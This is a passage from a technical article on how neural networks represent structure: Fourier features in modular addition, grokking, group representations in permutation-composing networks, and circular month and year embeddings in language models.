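That conclusion seems slightly too strong. In their own networks with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons already received a term in $a+b$, so attention had done a little of the multiplication. The two designs also differed clearly on one of Zhong and colleagues' two measures, although neither measure always distinguished them. More accurately, both designs mostly use the pizza's disc, and ordinary attention adds some multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats them as one algorithm, at a more abstract level. In both, the neurons of each frequency favour a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the different sets together identify the correct one, much as the Chinese Remainder Theorem recovers a number from its remainders.

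The older measures are still in use. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks modulo 31 under several learning rules and measured how little the correct score depended on $a-b$. Every run scored between 0.976 and 0.990, whereas Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.85 for a clock and 0.17 for a pizza. But these networks had separate weights for the two numbers, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that such networks score high because their phases differ, so the high scores need not indicate clocks. Both sides agree that the networks use waves, and they disagree about how the networks combine them.

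### Waves as the best solution

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that Fourier features maximise the margin for one kind of network. The margin on a single question is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong one, and the network's margin is the smallest such gap over all $p^2$ questions. In the $p=5$ example, $k=1$ alone has a margin of $1 - 0.309 = 0.691$. Since any network could raise its margin by making all its weights larger, the proof compares networks whose weights have the same total size.

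Their network has one hidden layer whose neurons square their input:

$$f(a,b)[c] = \sum_i \big(u_i(a) + v_i(b)\big)^2\, w_i(c).$$

Each neuron has three lists of weights: $u$ for the first number, $v$ for the second and $w$ for the answers. The proof begins with algebra. Averaged over all questions and all wrong answers, the gap that one neuron contributes is

$$\frac{2}{p^2(p-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{p-1} U_k V_k \overline{W_k},$$

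where $U_k$, $V_k$ and $W_k$ are the amounts of frequency $k$ in $u$, $v$ and $w$, written as complex numbers that also record the phase, and the bar reverses the phase. Different frequencies never multiply each other, because the task looks the same after a shift.

The best neuron has a single frequency because each term is a product of three amounts, while the limit on the neuron's weights applies to the sum of their squares. If a neuron divides its weights equally among $n$ frequencies, each amount shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$, each product by $n\sqrt n$, and the sum of $n$ products by $\sqrt n$. A neuron with two frequencies therefore achieves 71% of what it could with one.

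The network as a whole needs more than one frequency to maximize its margin, which depends on the smallest gap. In the $p=5$ example, using only $k=1$ gives an average gap of 1.25 and a smallest gap of 0.691. Splitting the weight equally between the two frequencies leaves the average at 1.25 but raises the smallest gap to 1.25. Morwani and colleagues proved that with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, every network with the maximum margin has one frequency per neuron and uses all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies. They also constructed a network that answers every question correctly without this structure, but its margin is lower.

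The theorem depends on an unusual regulariser (the term in the training objective that penalises large weights). This one adds up the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. The output of a neuron that squares its input also grows as the cube of its weights, so splitting one neuron's work among several leaves the penalty unchanged. The theorem does not cover the ordinary penalty, which adds up squares and would increase with such splitting. It also does not cover ReLU or training on only some of the pairs. In an experiment with ReLU and the ordinary penalty, neurons typically had about 90% of their power in one frequency, which is close to the prediction.

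Identifying the optimum also doesn't show that training reaches it, just as identifying the best honeycomb doesn't explain how bees come to build it. Morwani and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that the lowest point of the penalised loss approaches the maximum margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds that lowest point, although it came close in their experiments. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of its 56 frequencies, so maximising the margin cannot be the whole explanation there.

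### How frequencies compete during training

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied training itself. They trained a two-layer network of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs modulo 23. Afterwards each neuron's weights were close to a wave of a single frequency, for both its input weights $\theta$ and its output weights $\xi$:

$$\theta[j] = \alpha\cos(\omega j + \phi), \qquad \xi[j] = \beta\cos(\omega j + \psi).$$

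All 11 frequencies appeared among the neurons. Each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase, $\psi = 2\phi$. Neurons that shared a frequency had phases spread evenly around the circle, and amplitudes were similar throughout the network. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), which extends the analysis to other groups, reports single-frequency neurons modulo 15 too.

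Algebra explains why the doubled phase is useful. He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring for the analysis, which they justified by an experiment. The trained ReLU network still answered every question correctly when they swapped in squares or absolute values at test time, but fell to chance with $x$ or $x^3$. What matters seems to be the part of the function that treats $x$ and $-x$ alike. With squaring, one neuron's contribution to the score of candidate $j$ on the question $x+y$ is proportional to

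$$\cos^2\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\,\Big[\cos\omega(x+y-j) + 2\cos(\omega j + 2\phi) + \cos\big(\omega(x+y+j) + 4\phi\big)\Big].$$

Squaring a wave with phase $\phi$ produces one with phase $2\phi$, and an output phase of $2\phi$ cancels that phase. The first term in the brackets therefore does not depend on $\phi$, so every neuron of this frequency supports the same answer. The other two terms are noise that varies with $\phi$. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough to cancel this noise, because doubling or quadrupling these angles gives three evenly spaced directions.

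The factor in front is similar to the pizza's, and it leaves errors that the phases cannot remove. If all frequencies are equally represented, He and colleagues prove that the scores are proportional to

$$-1 + \frac p2\,\mathbb 1[j = x+y] + \frac p4\,\mathbb 1[j = 2x] + \frac p4\,\mathbb 1[j = 2y],$$

where $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the equation holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. For $3+4$ modulo 23, the correct answer 7 scores 10.5, but 6 and 8 each score 4.75, and every other candidate scores −1. As the weights grow, softmax gives almost all the probability to 7.

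So far this explains how the trained weights work. To explain how they arise, He and colleagues assume that the initial weights are very small. The network then gives every answer nearly the same probability, and the equations for gradient descent separate, neuron by neuron and frequency by frequency. For frequency $k$ in one neuron, let $D_k = 2\phi_k - \psi_k$ be the misalignment between its phases. Then, approximately,

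$$\dot\alpha_k = 2p\,\alpha_k\beta_k\cos D_k, \qquad \dot\beta_k = p\,\alpha_k^2\cos D_k, \qquad \dot D_k = -p\Big(4\beta_k - \frac{\alpha_k^2}{\beta_k}\Big)\sin D_k,$$

where a dot denotes the rate of change. Misalignment tends towards zero, which produces the doubled phase. A frequency grows fastest when it is well aligned, and the larger it is, the faster it grows. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron are perfectly aligned, with $\alpha_k = \sqrt2\,\beta_k$, and one starts twice as large as the other. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has not even doubled, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11. Small random differences at the start thus decide which frequency a neuron ends up with. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

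These dynamics are closely related to the optimality argument, because while the weights are small, minimising the loss is approximately the same as maximising the average gap between the correct answer and the others. The average gap favours one frequency per neuron but, as the $p=5$ example showed, it does not favour using many frequencies across the network. In the theorem about margins, the network needs many frequencies because of the hardest questions. In the lottery, the variety arises by chance because different neurons start with different advantages, so this explanation does not assume that training reaches an optimum.

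The proofs cover only the early part of training, for squaring neurons trained on all pairs. The alignment theorem assumes that each neuron starts with a single frequency, and the competition theorem assumes that all frequencies start at the same size. Squaring also works poorly in practice, since a few neurons grow much faster than the others and training becomes unstable. He and colleagues found that a ReLU neuron started on one frequency acquired small amounts of others, such as three and five times the original. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that even in the simplest case of the squaring-type theory, a neuron trained alone need not settle on one frequency. A single neuron is far below the width that Morwani and colleagues require.

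Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that He and colleagues presuppose waves by writing the weights in terms of them. This is not a serious flaw, since any list of $p$ weights can be written as a sum of waves, and He and colleagues derive the competition between waves rather than assuming it. But their approach leaves open why the equations separate in terms of waves rather than other functions. Wang and colleagues start from the training data. For a fixed first number $x$, they tabulate how often each second number occurs with each answer. Up to a constant factor, the table contains a 1 wherever the answer is the second number shifted by $x$, so multiplying by the table performs a shift. Waves are the only functions that every shift simply multiplies by a number. Because these tables govern the early gradient, the algebra of shifts enters the dynamics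 through the data.

### Grokking

When researchers hold back some of the pairs, these networks often show grokking, meaning they fit the training pairs quickly but answer the held-back pairs correctly only much later. In Nanda and colleagues' main experiment, test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data. By tracking the five frequencies, they showed that the change was more gradual than it looked. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes, then built up the waves until about pass 9,400 while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss fell only in a final cleanup phase, when weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, removed what remained of the memorised answers.

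He and colleagues also describe three stages in a network trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. During memorisation, the frequencies in each neuron compete as before, but the missing pairs disturb the competition and leave each neuron with a noisy mixture of frequencies. Training accuracy reaches 100% and test accuracy about 70%. The test figure is misleading because the network treats $x+y$ and $y+x$ identically, and about three-quarters of the test pairs appear in the training data in the other order. The network fails completely on test pairs whose reverse is also missing from the training data.

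In the second stage, the loss still pushes the weights to grow while weight decay prunes the weaker frequencies in each neuron, and the test loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss is so small that weight decay acts almost alone, and the last errors disappear slowly. This account differs from that of Nanda and colleagues in that their network's weights were already shrinking while the waves formed, whereas here they were still growing. It is based on measurements during training, and the theorems about small initial weights do not establish it.

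Experiments that change the weight decay provide more direct evidence. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or other regularisation. Wang and colleagues trained networks on data in which 10% of the answers were random. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything, including the random answers, and got none of the test questions right. With a coefficient of 0.0001, it still memorised the random answers but generalised almost perfectly, and with 0.0005 it generalised without memorising them. At 0.001, training failed to converge. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a neuron survives only if one of its frequencies grows fast enough to outpace the decay. Waves suited the task equally well in all four cases, so their suitability cannot explain why only two of the networks generalised.

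## What group theory settles about a network and what it leaves open

Waves suit modular addition because a shift multiplies each wave by a number. Other operations lack this property, and for some of them the order of the inputs matters. Group theory describes what replaces waves in such tasks. Researchers have used it to interpret trained networks and to prove what training will produce.

### The six symmetries of a triangle

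An equilateral triangle has six symmetries: doing nothing, rotating by 120° or 240°, and reflecting in one of three lines. Each rearranges the three corners, and together they give every possible rearrangement. Performing one symmetry after another always gives one of the six, and every symmetry has an inverse that undoes it. A set whose elements combine and have inverses in this way is a group if one element does nothing and $(ab)c = a(bc)$ for all elements.

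Here $ab$ means performing $b$ and then $a$. Suppose $b$ swaps corners 1 and 2, and $a$ sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Then $ab$ swaps corners 1 and 3, but $ba$ swaps corners 2 and 3.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every element $g$ so that $\rho(ab) = \rho(a)\rho(b)$. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller independent blocks. The triangle's symmetry group has three irreducible representations. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every element. The sign representation assigns 1 to doing nothing and to the rotations, and −1 to the reflections. The third assigns each symmetry the 2×2 matrix that performs it in the plane.

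The irreducible representations have dimensions 1, 1 and 2, and the squares of these dimensions add up to 6, the number of symmetries. For every finite group, the squares add up to the number of elements if complex numbers are allowed. This matters for networks because a neuron has one weight per group element for each input. The six weights for an input can always be written in exactly one way as a combination of six matrix entries, one from each one-dimensional representation and four from the 2×2 matrices. The coefficients are the Fourier transform of the weights on the group.

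The integers modulo $p$ also form a group under addition, called a cyclic group. Its irreducible representations are the $p$ waves $\chi_k$, which all have dimension 1. The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the rotation matrix for $a+b-c$ is twice the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. In any group, one can score a candidate $c$ by the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, which is highest when $c = ab$. For the triangle, the traces are as follows.

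| $abc^{-1}$ is | Doing nothing | A rotation | A reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum, each row times its dimension | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The two-dimensional representation identifies the right answer by itself. The sign representation only reveals whether the answer is a reflection.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks actually carry out this algebra. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to compose pairs of permutations from $S_5$, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Its irreducible representations have dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. In their account, a network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores each candidate by the trace.

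The network they examined most closely used the sign representation and the 4-dimensional standard representation. Each permutation can be written as a 5×5 matrix that rearranges coordinates. These matrices all leave $(1,1,1,1,1)$ unchanged, and their action on the other four dimensions is the standard representation.

Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence. The traces of the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. The input weights occupied only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, 16 for the matrix entries of the standard representation and one for the sign representation. Neurons divided cleanly between the two representations, and the entries of $\rho(ab)$ could be recovered from their activations. Finally, ablating the directions for the standard $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while ablating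 those for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ had no effect.

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and disagreed. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations of five objects that leave object 5 in place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same element of the group gives a coset. For example, the 24 permutations that send 5 to 1 are a coset of that subgroup.

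In one example, a neuron detects whether $ab$ sends 5 to 1. The five places have the values $v = 4, 2, 0, -2, -4$. The neuron receives the value of the place that $a$ sends to 1, minus the value of the place where $b$ sends 5. If these are the same place, the difference is zero and $ab$ sends 5 to 1. If the neuron fires, $ab$ does not send 5 to 1, and the output weights favour answers outside the coset of permutations that do. Enough neurons of this kind leave only one possible answer.

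Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ for the one that best fitted each neuron. Across 128 networks for $S_5$ and 100 for permutations of six objects, over 99.2% of neurons had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. Usually the inputs hardly varied within a coset. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the sign representation.

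The algebra could not settle this dispute, because both methods work and can even give the same scores. The number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place is the number of cosets of the "5 goes to 1" kind that contain both permutations, and it always equals the trace of the standard representation plus one. Scores that match the trace are therefore evidence for either method.

Chughtai and colleagues' ablation has the same limitation. Whether $ab$ sends 5 to 1 is a combination of a constant and the entries of the standard $\rho(ab)$, so removing those directions also removes the coset information. Unlike the algebra, the ablation did show that this network's answers depended on the standard representation, although others would have suited the task. It did not show how the network computed with that representation.

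Stander and colleagues tested their coset account by intervening on the network. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it perfect. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which they thought the matrix account did not predict. But *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so those networks cannot have used the coset method. The coset account could have failed these tests, but passing them was weak evidence for it.

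### How both accounts can be partly right

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. In the standard representation, the five objects correspond to five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each permutation rearranges these points. (For the triangle, they are its three corners in the plane.) The values $v$ are the positions of the points along a single line. A neuron's weights are therefore both combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed.

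The new part is how the neurons work together. There is one neuron, or a group of neurons with the same combined effect, for each pair of points, and all of them use the same line. When the neuron for "$j$ goes to $i$" fires, it lowers the score of every candidate that sends $j$ to $i$, relative to the others. Adding up these reductions gives

$$\text{score}(c) = \text{constant} - \sum_k \max\big(0,\; v_{r(k)} - v_k\big), \qquad r = a^{-1}cb^{-1}.$$

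If $c = ab$, then $r$ leaves every point in place, so there is no reduction. If the values all differ, any other $r$ sends some point to one with a higher value, so every wrong answer has a reduction. When the corners of the triangle have values 1, 0 and −1, the reductions for the five wrong answers are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2.

To test the account, Wu and colleagues turned it into proofs about accuracy. For each trained network, a program builds an idealised version that follows the account exactly. The program calculates the idealised network's margin, which is the same for every question because of the symmetry, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must answer correctly wherever the margin exceeds this bound.

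This guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their 100 networks on $S_5$, in about a third of the time needed to check all 14,400 questions. Their proofs based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network, though the coset account may still be true but too incomplete to support a proof. The successful proofs are stronger evidence than the interventions, because they show that the proposed structure is enough to produce the answers. The method also shows which networks remain poorly understood. About half received a guarantee near zero, and many of these turned out to lack some of the pairs or to use different lines for different neurons.

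### When symmetry forces the weights

These studies describe weights after training. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) proved that symmetry can force weights into this form, whatever the training procedure. Their theorem concerns invariant networks, whose output stays the same when a group element acts on the input, for example by rotating an image.

The argument is simplest for a single neuron and a cyclic group. Let the input be a signal $x$ with one value per group element, and let the output be $\big|\sum_g W(g)x_g\big|$ with complex weights $W$. Shifting the signal has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so if the neuron is invariant to shifts, the shifted weights must produce the same outputs as the original ones. Two such neurons produce the same outputs only if their weights differ by a complex factor of size 1. Every shift therefore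 multiplies the weights by such a factor, which means the weights form a wave.

For other groups, the weights are matrices and the factor becomes a unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of a rotation or reflection. These factors must combine as the group elements do, so they form a representation. Marchetti and colleagues conclude that each unit's weights are an irreducible representation multiplied by a fixed matrix. If the weights of all units are also orthogonal and suitably scaled, together they recover the entire Fourier transform, up to these fixed matrices.

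The theorem requires a finite group, complex weights, and a model in which weights of equal size that give the same function differ only by unitary factors. Each unit's weights must also be varied enough to produce every possible matrix as output. The theorem extends to ordinary deep networks only if the first layer is complex with orthogonal weights and the later layers meet further conditions. It is unclear whether the theorem can cover attention.

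Within these limits, this is close to what Lange calls explanation by constraint, since no invariant network of the right kind could have had other weights. But the theorem doesn't explain why a network is invariant, and it doesn't directly cover the networks for $S_5$, whose answers must change when an input changes. Marchetti and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of signals related by an unknown symmetry, with a loss that rewarded invariance and orthogonal weights. They recovered the full multiplication tables of two different groups of the same size from the weights: the symmetries of the triangle and addition modulo 6.

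### Why each neuron settles on one representation

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (June 2026) studies training itself, for any finite group. The network has two layers, neurons that square their input, and separate weights for the two inputs. It trains on the group's complete table of products by projected gradient flow, a continuous version of gradient descent that keeps each weight vector at a fixed length. The scale of the output also stays fixed and small while the neurons learn their features.

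Each neuron has weights $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ for the inputs and $\xi$ for the answers. For each representation of dimension $d$, their Fourier coefficients are $d \times d$ matrices, written with hats. The theorem states that, with probability one over random starting weights, all coefficients vanish except those of one non-trivial irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The surviving matrices have rank one, which means that each is a column multiplied by a row. They are also aligned:

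$$\hat\xi \propto \hat\theta^2\hat\theta^1,$$

with a positive constant, and two similar relations hold for $\hat\theta^1$ and $\hat\theta^2$. For the triangle's two-dimensional representation, rank one means that an input weight has the form $u^\top\rho(g)v$: apply the symmetry $g$ to a fixed vector $v$ and measure the result along another vector $u$. For cyclic groups, the alignment says that the output phase is the sum of the two input phases.

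The proof begins by approximating the loss for small scores. The neurons then no longer affect one another, and each one climbs its own energy function,

$$\Omega = \sum_{\rho} d_\rho\, \mathrm{tr}\big(\hat\xi[\rho]^*\,\hat\theta^2[\rho]\,\hat\theta^1[\rho]\big),$$

where the sum runs over the non-trivial representations and the star denotes the conjugate transpose. As with waves, different representations never multiply each other. The rest of the proof examines every point where the climb could stop. Points with negative energy, and some with zero energy, are reachable only from starting weights that satisfy exact equalities, which random weights have no chance of doing. Points that mix representations or have higher rank are saddles, from which some direction still leads upwards, and a random start also avoids these with probability one. Only points with a single representation and rank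 one remain.

This explains more than a description of the finished weights could, but only for a simplified form of training. The approximate loss follows the true one only for a limited time, whereas the theorem describes the long run. The network also trains on every product, so the result does not cover grokking. The paper's proof that the resulting network answers every question correctly covers only groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter and no non-trivial representation is its own conjugate. The pattern is not peculiar to squaring, however, since Wu and colleagues had already observed rank-one matrices with the same relation between layers in ReLU networks on $S_5$.

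Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, reached a related result for squared error. Here too, each neuron initially climbs its own energy function, and with squaring neurons every local maximum belongs to a single real irreducible representation or a complex pair. Tian also derived scaling laws for how many training examples are needed to keep these maxima stable. With too few examples, other maxima appear that correspond only to memorisation. The predicted boundary between the two cases matched experiments well.

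Tian's analysis also suggests why grokking depends on weight decay. The output layer first fits the training answers using random hidden features. After that, the gradient reaching the hidden layer is roughly proportional to the weight decay, so without weight decay the hidden layer receives little gradient to learn from.

### Which representations a network learns

Group theory determines which representations are available, but networks do not use them equally. Over 50 training runs on $S_5$, Chughtai and colleagues found that the sign and standard representations were the most common and that the six-dimensional one never appeared. The standard representation was also much more common than the other four-dimensional one, which is the standard multiplied by the sign. This surprised them because the rarer one performs better for the same total size of weights.

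Wu and colleagues offer an explanation, based on the number of neurons required, for why networks learn some representations more often than others. The smallest suitable set of points has five members for the standard representation and ten for its rival, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Ranking all the representations by the size of this set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them.

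Squaring networks behave differently. In the June 2026 study, wide squaring networks trained on the permutations of four objects learned larger representations more often, although Tian's analysis might suggest the opposite, because the energy at a maximum falls as the dimension rises. A representation of dimension $d$ has $d^2$ coefficients, so a larger one typically starts with a larger share of a neuron's random weights, and training amplifies this advantage. By that reasoning, the six-dimensional representation of $S_5$ should start with 30% of the weights, more than any other, but it never appeared in Chughtai and colleagues' ReLU networks.

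## Why months lie on a circle in language models

Language models also place some concepts on circles, even though nobody trains them specifically to add months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found examples in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a larger model with public weights. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and then grouped directions that pointed in similar ways. One group in GPT-2 responded to months. When its activations were projected onto a suitable plane, the twelve months lay in order around a circle. The days of the week formed another circle, and both circles also appeared in Mistral.

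Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the Mistral activations in three dimensions and found that the circles bend out of the plane. They also found two loops in an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors, one for the days of the year and one for colours in the order of the colour wheel. The years of the twentieth century lay along a winding curve in GPT-2. Gurnee and Tegmark had already shown that a weighted sum of a language model's activations can give a city's latitude or longitude, so the activations contain a kind of map.

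*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains the circle, the curve and the map by one property of text. How often two months, years or places appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in time or space.

### From word counts to vectors

The explanation starts with word embeddings, models that give every word one fixed vector. The best-known training method, word2vec, adjusts the vectors so that words which often appear close together have a large dot product. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together in a short stretch of text, and $P_i$ the frequency of word $i$. If words occurred independently, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The departure from independence is

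$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

This is 0 for unrelated words, 1 for a pair that occurs together three times as often as chance predicts, and never more than 2.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, proved that a close relative of word2vec learns the strongest patterns in this table. They replaced the loss with a polynomial that approximates it while the vectors are small, and weighted the word pairs so that every entry of $M$ counts equally. Apart from constants, the loss is then

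$$\sum_{i,j}\big(w_i\cdot w_j - M_{ij}\big)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$. Vectors with a few hundred dimensions cannot reproduce a table for 25,000 words exactly. The best approximation uses the eigenvectors of $M$, which are lists of numbers that multiplication by $M$ only rescales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. If $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, each scaled to length 1, the best vector for word $i$ is

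$$w_i = \big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,v_2(i),\ \dots\big),$$

or any rotation of this arrangement.

The proof also shows that gradient descent, starting from very small weights, learns the eigenvectors one at a time, strongest first, until it has used all the dimensions. Training therefore reaches the optimum for word embeddings, which the theorem about margins did not establish for modular addition. The proof holds only for the simplified loss, but vectors trained with that loss on Wikipedia closely resembled those from ordinary word2vec.

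### Four seasons

Suppose that the words are the four seasons, and that $M$ has the entry 3 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. (Real entries cannot exceed 2, but the scale makes no difference here.) In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3&1&0&1\\ 1&3&1&0\\ 0&1&3&1\\ 1&0&1&3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Moving every season forward by one leaves the matrix unchanged. Its eigenvectors are waves, for the same reason that waves suit modular addition.

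| Eigenvector | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying the cosine $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ by the matrix gives $(3, 0, -3, 0)$, for example, which confirms its eigenvalue.

The constant eigenvector gives every season the same coordinate, so it cannot separate them. The middle pair produces the circle. After scaling, it puts winter at $(1.22, 0)$, spring at $(0, 1.22)$, summer at $(-1.22, 0)$ and autumn at $(0, -1.22)$. Because the sine is the cosine shifted by one season, the two eigenvalues must be equal, so the seasons lie on a circle rather than an ellipse. The alternating eigenvector puts winter and summer 0.5 above the plane of the circle and spring and autumn 0.5 below it.

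Symmetry guarantees waves, but not that the slowest wave is the strongest. If opposite seasons appeared together more often than neighbouring ones, as in the row $(3, 0, 1, 0)$, the constant and alternating eigenvectors would both have eigenvalue 4, and the middle pair only 2. Two-dimensional vectors would separate winter and summer from spring and autumn, and there would be no circle. The explanation therefore also requires that co-occurrence in text falls as the interval grows.

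Both facts hold approximately for months on Wikipedia. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence depends mostly on the interval between two months and falls off roughly exponentially. For many evenly spaced words with this pattern, they derived the amplitude of the wave that completes $n$ cycles a year:

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls. The amplitude shrinks as $n$ grows, so the once-a-year pair comes first and gives the circle. But whatever the value of $\sigma$, the twice-a-year waves have more than half the amplitude of the once-a-year ones. The circle of months should therefore bend noticeably in a third dimension, into the shape of a saddle. This fits the bends that Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral.

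### Years and places

Years do not repeat in a cycle, so their co-occurrence table is not circulant. Its entries still depend only on the interval between two years, and Karkada and colleagues solved for the eigenvectors exactly when co-occurrence falls off exponentially with that interval. The eigenvectors are again sines and cosines, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers of cycles. When co-occurrence falls slowly, the first component rises steadily from the oldest year to the newest, while the second rises and then falls, so plotting them together gives an arch. Adding the faster waves produces the ripples seen in three-dimensional plots of years.

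The case of places is less exact, because towns and states do not lie on a regular grid. Karkada and colleagues constructed a table for the 48 contiguous US states in which the co-occurrence of two states depends only on the distance between their centres, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The strongest eigenvectors vary slowly across the country and resembled the main components of the states' vectors in Wikipedia embeddings, in the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 2 2B, the comparison leaves out the strongest component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

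### Testing the waves

Besides the overall shapes, the theory predicts that any two components of the years, plotted against each other, trace a Lissajous curve, the figure drawn by a point that swings from side to side at one frequency and up and down at another. Karkada and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ from the co-occurrence counts and did not adjust the curves to fit the vectors. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves closely, apart from kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that their years do not fit the pattern.

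The explanation also predicts the error of linear probes, which are weighted sums of a vector's components that researchers fit to recover a quantity such as the year. A probe has to approximate a straight line with a sum of waves, and each faster wave improves the approximation. As the number of components $r$ grows, the squared error should fall roughly as $1/r$ for years and as $1/\sqrt r$ for places, which have two coordinates. In tests on the years since 1900, the error on the 60 years used to fit the probe fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the remaining years rose sharply as $r$ approached 60, which is expected when a probe has as many weights as examples, but penalizing large weights removed this peak.

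These tests support the assumption about text more directly than they support the account of learning. Karkada and colleagues computed their Wikipedia vectors from the eigenvectors of $M$ rather than training them by gradient descent. The claim that training finds such vectors rests on the 2025 result. There is no derivation for language models, which have a different loss and many layers. The evidence for them is that the months and years in Gemma 2 2B form shapes much like the predicted ones. Some differences have simple causes, such as Gemma splitting years into digits, which makes it represent 1735, 1835 and 1935 as more alike than the theory predicts.

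The theory also assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but for Wikipedia text about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough to derive the waves. On real data, their predictions match the frequencies and relative amplitudes well but usually get the overall scale wrong.

The clearest failure is "May", whose embedding lies away from the circle because the word is also a verb. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the main components of the months. Gemma also misplaces "May" when it receives the word alone. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the activation moves towards its place on the circle as it passes through the layers. A theory that gives each word one vector can explain at most the circular arrangement, not how context moves "May" towards it.

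### Deleting the evidence

Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, which turned all 144 month-month entries of $M$ into zeros. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for all 25,000 words in the vocabulary. Surprisingly, the months (excluding "May") still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the original entries.

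If the circle came only from the table of months, it should have disappeared. It survived because other words also have seasons. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that word $i$ is most common at time of year $t_i$, so that its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t-t_i)\big),$$

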